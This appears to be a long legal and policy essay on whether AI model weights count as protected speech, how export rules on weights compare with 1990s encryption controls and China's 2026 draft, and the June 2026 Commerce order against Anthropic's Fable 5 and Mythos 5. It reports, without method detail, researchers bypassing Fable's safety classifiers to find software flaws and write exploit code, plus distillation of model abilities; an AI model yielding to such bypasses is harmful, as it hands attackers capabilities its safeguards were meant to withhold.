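Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, wrote two years before the Third Circuit ruled, but his argument covers most of the court's five factors. He argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, whereas they use weights to make a computer run a model. He shows a toy model's source code next to its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even an expert can't see what the numbers mean. MIT Press could print PGP as a book, but a model with 1.05 trillion weights, printed at a thousand numbers to a page, would fill about two million 500-page volumes, and nobody would learn anything by reading them.

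But people learn a great deal from having a model's weights, and the judges in *Junger* might have called that an exchange of ideas. Rozenshtein answers with an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who criticised *Junger* soon after the decision. Letting someone take a padlock apart teaches them more about how it works than any written description, so by the reasoning in *Junger*, the padlock is an expressive means of exchanging ideas about padlocks. Everything else would be expressive about itself in the same way, and the line between speech and conduct would disappear. Kerr's other example, which the Third Circuit borrowed, is that robbing a bank is the most instructive way to teach bank robbery.

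In *Securing the Weights*, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) reach the same conclusion as Rozenshtein. They regard sharing weights as conduct and treat a model's outputs separately, because the people who read them have their own rights.

A developer might answer that weights do nothing until a separate program loads them. Defense Distributed made the same argument about its files, which it called "mere information stores". The argument probably wouldn't help much, because the Third Circuit asked what the files communicated and to whom, and a file that does nothing on its own doesn't necessarily communicate anything.

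Some releases could fare better under this test than others. A company that posts weights so that businesses can build chatbots can show a court little besides the weights' function. A university group would have a better case if it published the weights from several stages of a training run, with a paper inviting colleagues to check its claims about how the model learned. It would still need to tell the court who studies the weights and what they find out.

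### Arguments that weights are speech

In March 2024 the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, and Mozilla led a letter to the Commerce Department, which was reportedly considering export controls on AI models. The signatories warned in the letter, which R Street published as *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), that such controls "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". They make their legal argument in one footnote, where they cite *Junger* and *Bernstein* and predict that courts may find that the government hasn't justified the restriction, as courts did with encryption source code. This makes the precedents sound firmer than they are, because the *Junger* court never decided whether the government had justified its rules, and the *Bernstein* opinion has no force. Both cases also concerned code that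 people read. In its own comment two days later, CDT (2024) wrote more cautiously that the government might need to tailor its policy to satisfy the First Amendment.

The Abundance Institute, a non-profit that favours light regulation of new technology, made a bolder argument. Chilson and Whitehair (2024), in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA)*, accept that weights communicate with a computer but argue that this is speech too. They quote a passage from *Bernstein* about the paper roll of a player piano, which the law protects even though it directs the instrument and not a musician. Recipes and do-it-yourself manuals are also functional, and nobody doubts that they are speech.

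The piano-roll passage comes from the 1996 district court ruling, and the Ninth Circuit panel declined to go that far. The Second Circuit later rejected the idea when it held that commands to a computer are never protected. A recipe is a weak comparison because a cook reads it and decides what to do. A piano roll is a better one because it produces music when played, much as a language model produces text when run, and text is what the First Amendment most obviously protects. But this argument is about the outputs, so it supports the rights of people who want to read them more than the rights of whoever posts the file.

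Those readers do have rights, because the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information as well as to speak. Barthold (2026) argues in *AI + 1A* that this right lets Americans encounter ideas from any source, including an AI model. Rozenshtein partly agrees. He reasons that the government couldn't ban the sale of a video game because its object code isn't speech, and that a ban on weights might similarly violate users' rights if it kept them from using the model. But he replies that most people use hosted models and never need the weights. That was a fair answer in 2024, but it fails if the government also cuts off the hosted model, as it did in June 2026. The Legion LegalTech suit, however, concerns access to hosted models and not the publication of weights. His answer also does little for a user who wants a private copy that no company can monitor, change or withdraw.

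Another argument is that weights are scientific data. Scientists routinely publish readings from seismographs and DNA sequencers, which are as meaningless to the naked eye as weights. Interpretability researchers, who study what a model's internal numbers do, use software to find patterns in weights much as other scientists do with their data. The CDT and Mozilla letter cites work showing that auditors can interpret a model more thoroughly when they have its weights. Rozenshtein concedes that weights are, in a sense, a compressed version of the training data, but answers that their main use is still to run the model.

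However, main use may be the wrong standard, at least in the Third Circuit, where the judges excluded purely functional code, a narrower category than mostly functional code. A publisher who really is addressing researchers might therefore qualify for protection even if nearly everyone else who downloads the file just runs it. Kerr's padlock comparison is still an obstacle, because locksmiths study locks too, and no one designed the weights to tell researchers anything. The comparison is imperfect, since a padlock contains information only about padlocks, while weights also contain a good deal about the text they were trained on.

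Some writers look instead at the developer's choices. Barthold compares choosing a model's training data, objectives and guardrails to the editorial decisions that the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, starts from *303 Creative* (2023), in which the Court treated a designer's wedding websites as pure speech. Anthropic's employees write a "constitution" of values and train Claude to follow it, and Özden argues that this training is also expressive. These arguments would help most against a law dictating a model's values or what it may say. Chilson and Whitehair likewise want strict scrutiny for any rule that makes models answer in ways the government prefers. The arguments are much less useful against a ban on publishing weights above a certain level of capability, because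 such a ban would apply whatever values the developer had chosen.

### If a court did call it speech

Even if a court held that the First Amendment covers weights, the developer could still lose, as the publisher did in *Corley*. Much would depend on why the government wanted to stop the release. If officials feared that a model could break into computers by itself, a court could treat the restriction as aimed at function, like the ban on the DVD program. If they feared that it would explain to people how to make a weapon, they would be restricting a file because of what its users might read. That looks more like a rule about content, which would call for strict scrutiny. The distinction was easy to draw for the DVD program, because unlocking a disk conveys no information to anyone, but it is harder to draw for a language model, whose function is to produce text.

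The timing of a lawsuit could matter as much as its outcome. Von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?* describes an earlier case about the gun files that is closer to an export rule on weights than any encryption case is. In May 2013, days after the Liberator appeared, the State Department ordered Defense Distributed to take the files down. The department said that putting technical data on the open internet released it to foreigners and was therefore an unlicensed export. The company sued in 2015 and asked the court to let it publish while the case went on.

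The Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the ban in 2016, without deciding whether the files were speech. The majority reasoned that nobody could recall the files once they were published, whereas a wrongful ban would last only until the end of the case. The dissenting judge objected that the government can't impose a prior restraint on lawful, unclassified information just by invoking national security. The judge added that the export rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence, with no meaningful court review. The government settled in 2018. According to a State Department spokesman, the Justice Department had advised that the government would probably lose on First Amendment grounds.

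The majority's reasoning would apply equally well to weights. Five years passed between the department's letter and the settlement. If the training compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, it falls more than 200-fold over five years, and by then few people would still want the model. So the government could eventually lose such a case and still get nearly all the delay it wanted.

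### What is settled and what is pending

Academic papers and human-readable source code are well protected, and Rozenshtein says his argument against protecting weights doesn't extend to either. Protection for source code has been slightly weaker in the Third Circuit since February 2026, because a publisher there must now show some expressive use. Export rules also exclude most published material, but the Commerce Department wrote that exclusion and can change it.

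No appeals court is known to have ruled on weights, but courts have begun to hear First Amendment claims about other aspects of AI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports on a challenge to A.B. 2013, a California law that makes developers disclose information about their training data. The court found that the law probably compels only commercial speech, which gets weaker protection, and probably doesn't violate the First Amendment. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where a free-speech group is supporting the law, according to the Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*. Several of the largest American AI developers are based in that circuit. A judge there deciding a case about weights would have a withdrawn opinion on source code and a comparison with aeronautical charts as guidance.

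The Supreme Court may soon clarify the law on code. In its August 2026 petition, Defense Distributed argues that the Third and Sixth Circuits disagree about when code's function affects its First Amendment protection. The Sixth Circuit requires the government to justify restricting source code even if the code is functional, while the Third Circuit requires the publisher to prove first that the code is expressive. Within about two weeks of the Third Circuit's decision, a federal district court in Florida adopted its five factors and also denied temporary relief to a plaintiff who had not supplied enough facts.

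New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition. The U.S. Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026) shows that the Court asked for a response on 24 September and that the state filed its brief opposing review on 25 November. As of early December, it showed no decision on whether the Court would take the case. Even if the Court took the case and adopted the Sixth Circuit's rule, it would remain unclear whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights, because the rule rests on programmers reading source code to learn from each other, and they don't read weights.

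## How do export rules on weights compare with those on encryption?

An export rule for software needs a test to separate the versions companies can send abroad freely from those that need a licence. In the 1990s, the US government used key length as the test for encryption. In January 2025, it issued a rule that used training compute as the test for AI weights. China proposed a rule in October 2026 with the same compute threshold and two alternative tests. Only the encryption rules have a record of results, because the US government never enforced its rule on weights and China's is still a draft.

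### Forty bits, then fifty-six

The State Department loosened its case-by-case licensing of encryption in stages. In 1989 it exempted products that used cryptography only for purposes such as access control, because they did not hide messages. Under the 1992 deal with software publishers, products that used the ciphers RC2 or RC4 with a 40-bit key moved to the Commerce Department's easier rules after a special review of seven or fifteen days. Products with stronger encryption still needed case-by-case licenses, which took longer.

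Companies designed their products to comply with the export rules on encryption. Netscape made a US edition of its web browser with 128-bit keys and an international edition with 40-bit keys. The US edition was so much trouble to get that most users, even Americans, ended up with the weaker one. The weaker edition was easy for Netscape to make because the same cipher also works with a short key. An export edition of an AI model would be harder to make, because the developer would have to train a second, smaller model to stay under a limit on training compute.

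Executive Order 13026 moved civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996. Under a new policy that accompanied it, a company could export 56-bit products if it promised to add key recovery, a way for the authorities to obtain the keys, by the end of 1998. Encryption still faced stricter controls than the other goods on that list. The order set aside the usual test of foreign availability, so exporters could not rely on the existence of an equivalent foreign product. It also declared that encryption software was not "technology" under the export rules. The department's regulations then excluded electronic encryption source code from the exemption for published information, so Junger needed a licence to post his programs.

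In 1999 the department allowed 56-bit products without key recovery, and in January 2000 it dropped the limit on key length for retail products.

### Why no key length worked for long

A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, which was a wide margin against a personal computer of 1992. But in July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours. The machine cost less than $250,000 and tried about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed it could try every 40-bit key in twelve seconds and every 56-bit key in about nine days.

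The government needed export products that were strong enough for businesses to buy and weak enough for the NSA to read. Soon no key length met both requirements, because as computing got cheaper, companies and criminal gangs with modest budgets could also break any encryption the NSA could break. An unchanged 40-bit browser protected its users less each year. Raising the limit to 56 bits helped only briefly, and a 128-bit key was too strong for the NSA. The machine that broke a 56-bit key in 1998 would have needed about 10²⁰ years to break a 128-bit one.

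### Control number 4E091

The Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, issued the first US export rule on weights in 2025 as part of its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule was about chips, but it also put the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) on the control list, under the number 4E091. The bureau explained in the preamble that such models could support cyberattacks and military uses, and could help people without expertise produce chemical or biological weapons by giving instructions and solving problems along the way.

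The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the bureau considered training compute a reasonable proxy for a model's performance. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) adds that later training such as fine-tuning (adapting a finished model with extra data) counted towards the total, but collecting and selecting the data did not. Other parts of an AI system, such as the architecture and supporting code, did not necessarily fall under the new classification number. The encryption rules, by contrast, had covered source code, which people can read and learn from.

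A legal analysis on Mondaq describes three exclusions from the controls on weights. The first covered published weights. Software generally counts as published when the public can get it and pass it on without restriction, so an open-weight model's licence terms could affect whether it qualified. The second covered closed models made by improving a published one, as long as the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or a tenth of the total, whichever was higher. The third covered closed models trained with less compute than the strongest published model.

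Because of that last exclusion, the threshold could rise without any action by officials. If a developer published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, every closed model below that figure would immediately no longer be controlled, including models that had previously needed a licence. The exclusion amounts to a foreign-availability test within the definition of the controlled item, and the 1996 order had refused to allow such a test for encryption. It makes the rule harder to attack as pointless, because the government would not be restricting a closed model when a stronger one was free to download.

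The exclusion for published weights is harder to reconcile with the preamble. A person without expertise who wants help with a biological weapon is more likely to download an open-weight model than to obtain a closed one from a company's servers. The rule did not restrict such downloads, and was better suited to stopping a rival state or company from getting a copy of an expensive closed model.

### Which models were above the line

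Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the calculation is:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

The training compute for one of the largest open-weight models of its day was 38 percent of the threshold. Meta would have had to train a model of that size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Publication would have exempted the model anyway, but a closed model of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens, would also have been free of export controls.

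DeepSeek's V3, released five months later, has a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Its training compute therefore depends on the 37 billion weights in use at a time, not on the full 671 billion. With 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's figure. Yet V3 did at least as well as Llama 3.1 on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported. A rising floor based on compute would not reflect this kind of progress, so a closed model could stay controlled even if an efficient open model matched it in every useful respect.

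In January 2025, the bureau didn't believe that any existing model met the criteria, according to Mondaq. Within six months, Grok 4 probably did. If its training took 246 million chip-hours and the chips ran at a third of their rated speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, it used roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The estimate of chip-hours is uncertain, but it would have to be about three times too high for Grok 4 to fall below the line.

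### Allies, data centres and foreign models

The rule formally required a licence to send controlled weights to any country. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Designed to Protect American AI* (2025) explains that, in practice, companies with headquarters in the United States or any of 18 allied places, from Australia to Taiwan, could receive them almost anywhere outside China and other arms-embargoed countries. Other applicants faced a presumption of denial. The deemed-export rule did not apply to permanent employees of companies from the allied group. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was much broader, covering all foreign nationals.

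Some of the conditions dealt with theft, which the encryption rules did not need to cover because exporters of encryption software wanted customers to have the product. A company that moves closed weights to a data centre abroad wants nobody else to get them. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) required companies that used this exemption for facilities outside the allied group to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how fast data could leave. Any interface fast enough to leak the whole model in six months had to be a narrow one built for a defined task, such as answering queries. For a 2.1-terabyte file, that threshold is about one megabit a second, slower than an ordinary home connection.

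The rule also applied to weights made abroad. US export law already covered some foreign goods if the factory that made them used American equipment, and 4E091 extended this to AI by treating a data centre as the factory and the weights as its product. A Brazilian company that trained a large enough closed model in Brazil on US-controlled chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to a company in Argentina. The rule would also have covered a fine-tuned or compressed version. The company would not have needed a licence if it had published the weights.

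American officials had no comparable claim over encryption in the 1990s. A foreign programmer who wrote an encryption program on a home computer had no obligation to them, even if the computer was American. Enforcing the claim over weights would still have been awkward, since a file of weights doesn't record which chips produced it. But the developers would have been easy to find. At a third of their rated speed, 50,000 of the chips used for Grok 4 would take about ten weeks to perform 10²⁶ operations, and few organisations anywhere own that many chips.

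### An unenforced rule

None of this was tried out, although companies were due to start complying on 15 May 2025. Shortly before that date, the bureau announced that its staff would not enforce the rule, which it would formally withdraw later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The rule stayed in the regulations for another year and a half, though people often give May 2025 as the date of its rescission.

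The formal end came in a rule of 15 November 2026, which mostly concerns renting out the computing power of chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule takes effect only when the bureau publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The bureau had not done so by 18 November.

The parallel with the crypto wars is weak here. The government loosened its encryption controls after years of evasion, lost sales and lawsuits. The new administration dropped 4E091, the control on closed weights, along with a much larger set of chip rules before anyone had to apply for a licence, so its repeal is no evidence of whether such a control can work.

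### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports, 23 of them in AI. Companies could not export six of the AI technologies and would need a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal in *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026). China has used this catalogue in trade disputes before. In 2020 it added algorithms after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

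The newsletter ChinaTalk (2026) sets out the proposed test for large models. A licence would be necessary for a model's core technology if the model meets any one of these conditions:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks among the world's top ten.

"Core technology" includes the weights, important checkpoints (copies saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training and use more efficient. This is much broader than 4E091 because it covers the know-how for building the next model as well as the current model's weights.

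No Chinese model meets the compute condition yet. ChinaTalk cites Epoch AI's estimate that the largest Chinese training runs have used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold. Four recent Chinese models meet the size condition, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. Mixture-of-experts designs explain most of the difference, because they allow many more weights without a matching rise in training compute. Chinese companies are short of chips and favour these designs, so parameter count identifies their leading models better than training compute does.

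Sources disagree about how widely the size and ranking conditions apply. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) links them to models trained on "important data", a legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treats training data as a separate ground for control. The firm's reading seems more likely, because the draft has its own exceptions for important data, such as when it makes up no more than 0.1 percent of the training set and the developer has certain safeguards in place. The firm notes that a model qualifying for such an exception would still be subject to the other tests.

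China's proposed export controls would not cover hosted services. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's assurance that foreigners could still reach Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was almost the reverse, since it concerned hosted models. Installing a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, though the ministry might license it automatically if the Chinese provider owned the servers.

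The proposed Chinese controls are more ambiguous about open-weight models. Anything already public is exempt. For new open-source work, a ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety, encourage open-source devt and sharing* promised automatic licences, which would let exports go ahead once the company had registered. Moonshot could then still publish the successor to Kimi K3, but it might have to tell the ministry first. That would give officials advance notice of the release, and a later government could make the licence less automatic. According to ChinaTalk, companies have a reason to publish their largest models before the rule becomes final.

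One part of the announcement took effect immediately, on 16 October. Companies must now register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let its owner come under foreign control. This includes deals already under way. ChinaTalk found no precedent for such an interim scheme and thinks the ministry wants data before it decides what to license. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced Technologies* (2026), it is still unsettled which activities companies must register.

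The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November and do not appear to have issued a final catalogue by 3 December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), posted on 1 December, described the final scope as undecided. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) also treated the document as a proposal two days later.

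### How the thresholds age

| | US encryption rules, 1992–2000 | 4E091, January 2025 | China's draft, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item controlled | Encryption products and source code | Weights of closed models | Weights, checkpoints, source code, architecture and training methods |
| Threshold | Keys over 40 bits, later over 56 | 10²⁶ training operations, or the compute of the strongest published model if higher | 10²⁶ operations, two trillion parameters or a top-ten rank |
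| How it ages | Freely exportable products protect less each year | Models below the line become more capable; open releases can raise the line | Growing models cross the size limits; the rank adjusts itself |
| Published material | Printed code free; electronic source code needed a licence until 2000 | Excluded | Excluded if already public; automatic licences promised for new open-source work |
| Reach abroad | American products, including resale | Also foreign weights trained on US-controlled chips | Technology leaving China, including through foreign takeovers |

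If governments leave them unchanged, export limits based on key length become stricter over time, while limits based on training compute become looser. Faster computers make 40-bit encryption easier to break, so the products a company may export become less secure. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same 10²⁶ operations, so a fixed compute limit leaves more capable models uncontrolled. The encryption rules became unbearable to the companies subject to them, which is less likely to happen with a compute rule. It is more likely to stay in force while models it doesn't cover gain the abilities it was meant to control.

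The compute needed for a given ability can fall quickly. If it falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ by October 2026. At the faster estimate of sixfold a year, it took about 4 × 10²⁴. China's largest training runs were already bigger than either figure. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), written for RAND, models the same process from the side of those who want a capability. As the cost of reproducing it falls, more of them find it worth having, and their demand further exceeds the access that governments will tolerate.

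Officials could lower the threshold each year to keep up, but the rule would then cover more and more developers, including small companies and universities, and most of the models it covered would be ordinary by the standards of the time. A fixed threshold also covers more models as leading developers spend more on training. China's limit of two trillion parameters will probably run into this problem first. According to The Straits Times, Alibaba announced plans in September 2026 for models of five to ten trillion parameters.

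The threshold in 4E091 rose as stronger open models appeared, which dealt with part of the problem by freeing weaker closed models from control. But it also let whoever published the largest open model set the American threshold. Chinese companies release many of the leading open-weight models, so if the US rule had survived, Beijing's licensing decisions could have helped determine which American weights Washington controlled.

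A top-ten rank doesn't need updating as models improve. It may be hard to apply, because the draft names no ranking body and allows rankings by overall performance, specialised ability, usage, safety or training efficiency, among other things. A model could therefore need a licence because it was popular. A model below the two size limits would become free to export once better models pushed it out of the top ten, even if it could still do everything that had worried the ministry.

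## Can access to a hosted model be controlled as an export?

A foreign customer can use a hosted model while its weights stay on the provider's servers, so export rules on weights don't restrict that use. In June 2026 the Commerce Department tried to control access instead, by ordering Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from foreign nationals. The order took effect within hours. Whether it was lawful depends on whether a company exports anything by providing a model's answers, and no court has decided that.

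### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each exchange and block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

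The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which relies on a copy seen by Bloomberg, reports that he required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could access either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Reuters also saw the letter, and its report, published in Dawn as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), adds that Lutnick cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern. He didn't explain what those agencies could do with the models.

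Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government. Because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, it disabled both models for everyone and left its older ones running. Americans and foreigners alike had to use a weaker product, as most American users of Netscape's browser did in the 1990s.

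Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had reported a way to bypass Fable's safeguards and get it to identify software flaws, and the government learned of their report. Rozenshtein recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, called the problem grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that if such findings were generally grounds for recalling a model, no leading developer could release anything.

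When Anthropic later tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, several less capable ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. In one case Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could use a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. If these results are right, the government withdrew a product whose reported ability foreigners could get elsewhere, as it often had with encryption. But Anthropic had an interest in the outcome. It also tested only what the Amazon researchers had got the model to do, so the tests can't rule out a more serious use of the same method.

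The government lifted the controls in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, quoted by Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees or to its own. Fable 5 was still unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

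Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, by the company's figures, blocks the reported method in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless programming work more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to important new models, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Both models now have successors that foreigners can use. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, as Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports. Ordinary subscribers can use a newer version, according to the company's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Security teams can apply to a verification programme for Mythos 5.2.

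### A licence requirement by letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can use an "is informed" letter to tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement binds the company at once, and the government doesn't publish the letter. The Bureau doesn't have to go through the usual federal process of publishing a proposed rule, taking comments and then publishing the final text.

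The department has often used these letters against sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. In April 2025 it used one to tell Nvidia that the company needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge. The only public record was Nvidia's stock-market filing, according to National Law Review. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic was broader than earlier ones. Such letters usually name specific customers who may be involved in weapons work, but Anthropic's covered every foreign national in the world, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

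The secrecy makes such an order harder to contest than the encryption rules, which anyone could read. Six days after Anthropic's shutdown, members of Congress wrote in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) that they were still relying on press accounts and conversations with experts to work out what the department had done.

Lutnick cited two legal authorities. One is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The other is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

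The first authority fits the order badly, because the order covers people with no link to Chinese military intelligence, such as a nurse in Canada. In an analysis on Mondaq, the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but finds no precedent for a worldwide ban on that basis. The government could answer that a Chinese agent can pose as a Canadian nurse, which the fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's own distillation complaints make plausible. But such an agent could also pose as an American, and the order left Americans free to use the models.

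The department had another control, the 2025 entry for closed weights, 4E091, which was still in the regulations but unenforced. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mistakenly assumes that officials couldn't have used the entry because they had rescinded it. The control would have done little for the department anyway, because Anthropic wasn't sending its weights to customers.

### Does a prompt release anything?

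The order covered two kinds of transaction, and the legal arguments differ slightly. A user in Paris raises the question of whether Anthropic has sent a controlled item out of the country. A French user in Chicago raises the question of a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. (The rules don't treat citizens or lawful permanent residents as foreign persons.)

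The user does not receive the model in either case. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that a release occurs only if a person learns something about the underlying technology. The ability to access an item is not enough, and seeing it briefly may not be either. A Fable customer sees no weights, source code or description of the architecture.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had also consistently treated remote access to software on a supplier's machines (cloud computing) as a service and not an export, as long as the supplier transferred no software or technology. Mayer Brown says that companies have relied widely on these opinions, and that the bureau still had them on its website after the order.

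Congress seems to have understood the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein take the bill as a sign that the department lacked this power. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

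For foreign users inside the United States, Anthropic could also argue from the deemed-export rule, which covers source code but expressly excludes object code. A company may give a foreign engineer in Chicago an ordinary finished program without the rule counting it as an export to the engineer's home country. It would be odd if giving the engineer only the program's answers did count.

The government's best reply relies on distillation. If customers can extract a model's abilities by asking it enough questions, then giving them access may amount to handing over the technology gradually. Harvard Law Review's essay responds by again comparing access to object code, which the rule excludes even though a skilled programmer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct something like the source code from it.

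That answer succeeds against the order as Lutnick wrote it, because almost no customers distil the model, but it is weaker against a narrower order. A licence requirement for traffic like the distillation campaign that Anthropic alleges MiniMax ran would cover an actual transfer of ability. Even then, the distiller gets a different set of weights that imitates some of the model's behaviour, and the department would have to persuade a judge that this counts as the release of Anthropic's technology.

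The essay also suggests that the exemption for published software might free Anthropic from export controls. This seems doubtful, because the hundreds of millions of people who could use the model could not obtain the software and pass it on.

The department would have a stronger case for controlling access by Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case of controlled technology, and a foreign engineer who works with them directly does receive them. But a control limited to these engineers would not cover any customers, and it would restrict some of the people best able to repair the safeguards. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?*, claim that a ban on foreign nationals locks most engineers at American AI companies out of their own models. They base this on a figure that up to 70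 percent of technical staff are foreign-born. Many foreign-born engineers are citizens or permanent residents, however, so the number affected must be smaller, and nobody has published it.

### Treating the answer as the export

Another theory is that each answer is the exported item, which avoids the problem of release. Under the regulations, controlled "technology" includes information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled product, regardless of who or what generated the information. If a model gives a user in Iran working instructions for part of a missile, the user has certainly received them.

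The fullest statement of this theory is Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, which describes tests by the Law Reform Institute. The institute worked with an expert who had classified information about military equipment for the State Department. It asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about several categories of such equipment. Every model produced information that would probably need a licence in at least one category. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were correct. The tests also concerned the State Department's munitions rules, not the Commerce rules that Lutnick used.

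On this view the exporter is the company that runs the hosted model, because it decides who gets access and what safeguards apply. Civil liability for export violations doesn't require intent, so a company might be liable even if a user bypassed the safeguards. The exemption for published information would cover many answers, since models are trained largely on public text. It might not cover an answer that combines scattered facts into something new, and a private reply to one person isn't a publication.

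Complying would be very hard. It can take an expert hours to decide whether one technical document is controlled, and the answer depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can misstate. A company could block whole subjects to be safe, but it would lose legitimate customers in aerospace, electronics and much of university engineering.

The output theory has a better legal foundation than the access theory, but it supports a much narrower control, because most answers from Fable contain nothing that any export rule covers. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use would make sense under this theory only if Anthropic's filters couldn't stop the dangerous answers, and whether they could was in dispute. Lutnick's letter didn't rely on this theory. It required a licence for the models themselves and, as Mayer Brown notes, did not identify any controlled product whose development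 or use required them. A rule about answers would also raise the free-speech problem again, and make it harder for the government to overcome, because an answer in plain English is much easier to call speech than a file of weights.

The Treasury's sanctions powers come closer to covering services themselves, and the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the statute that authorizes these powers forbids controls on "informational materials", and a language model's answers arguably qualify.

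### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in federal court in Washington, asking the judge to set the order aside (The Next Web, 2026). It claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export and emergency-powers statutes (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). Its complaint also made the argument about informational materials.

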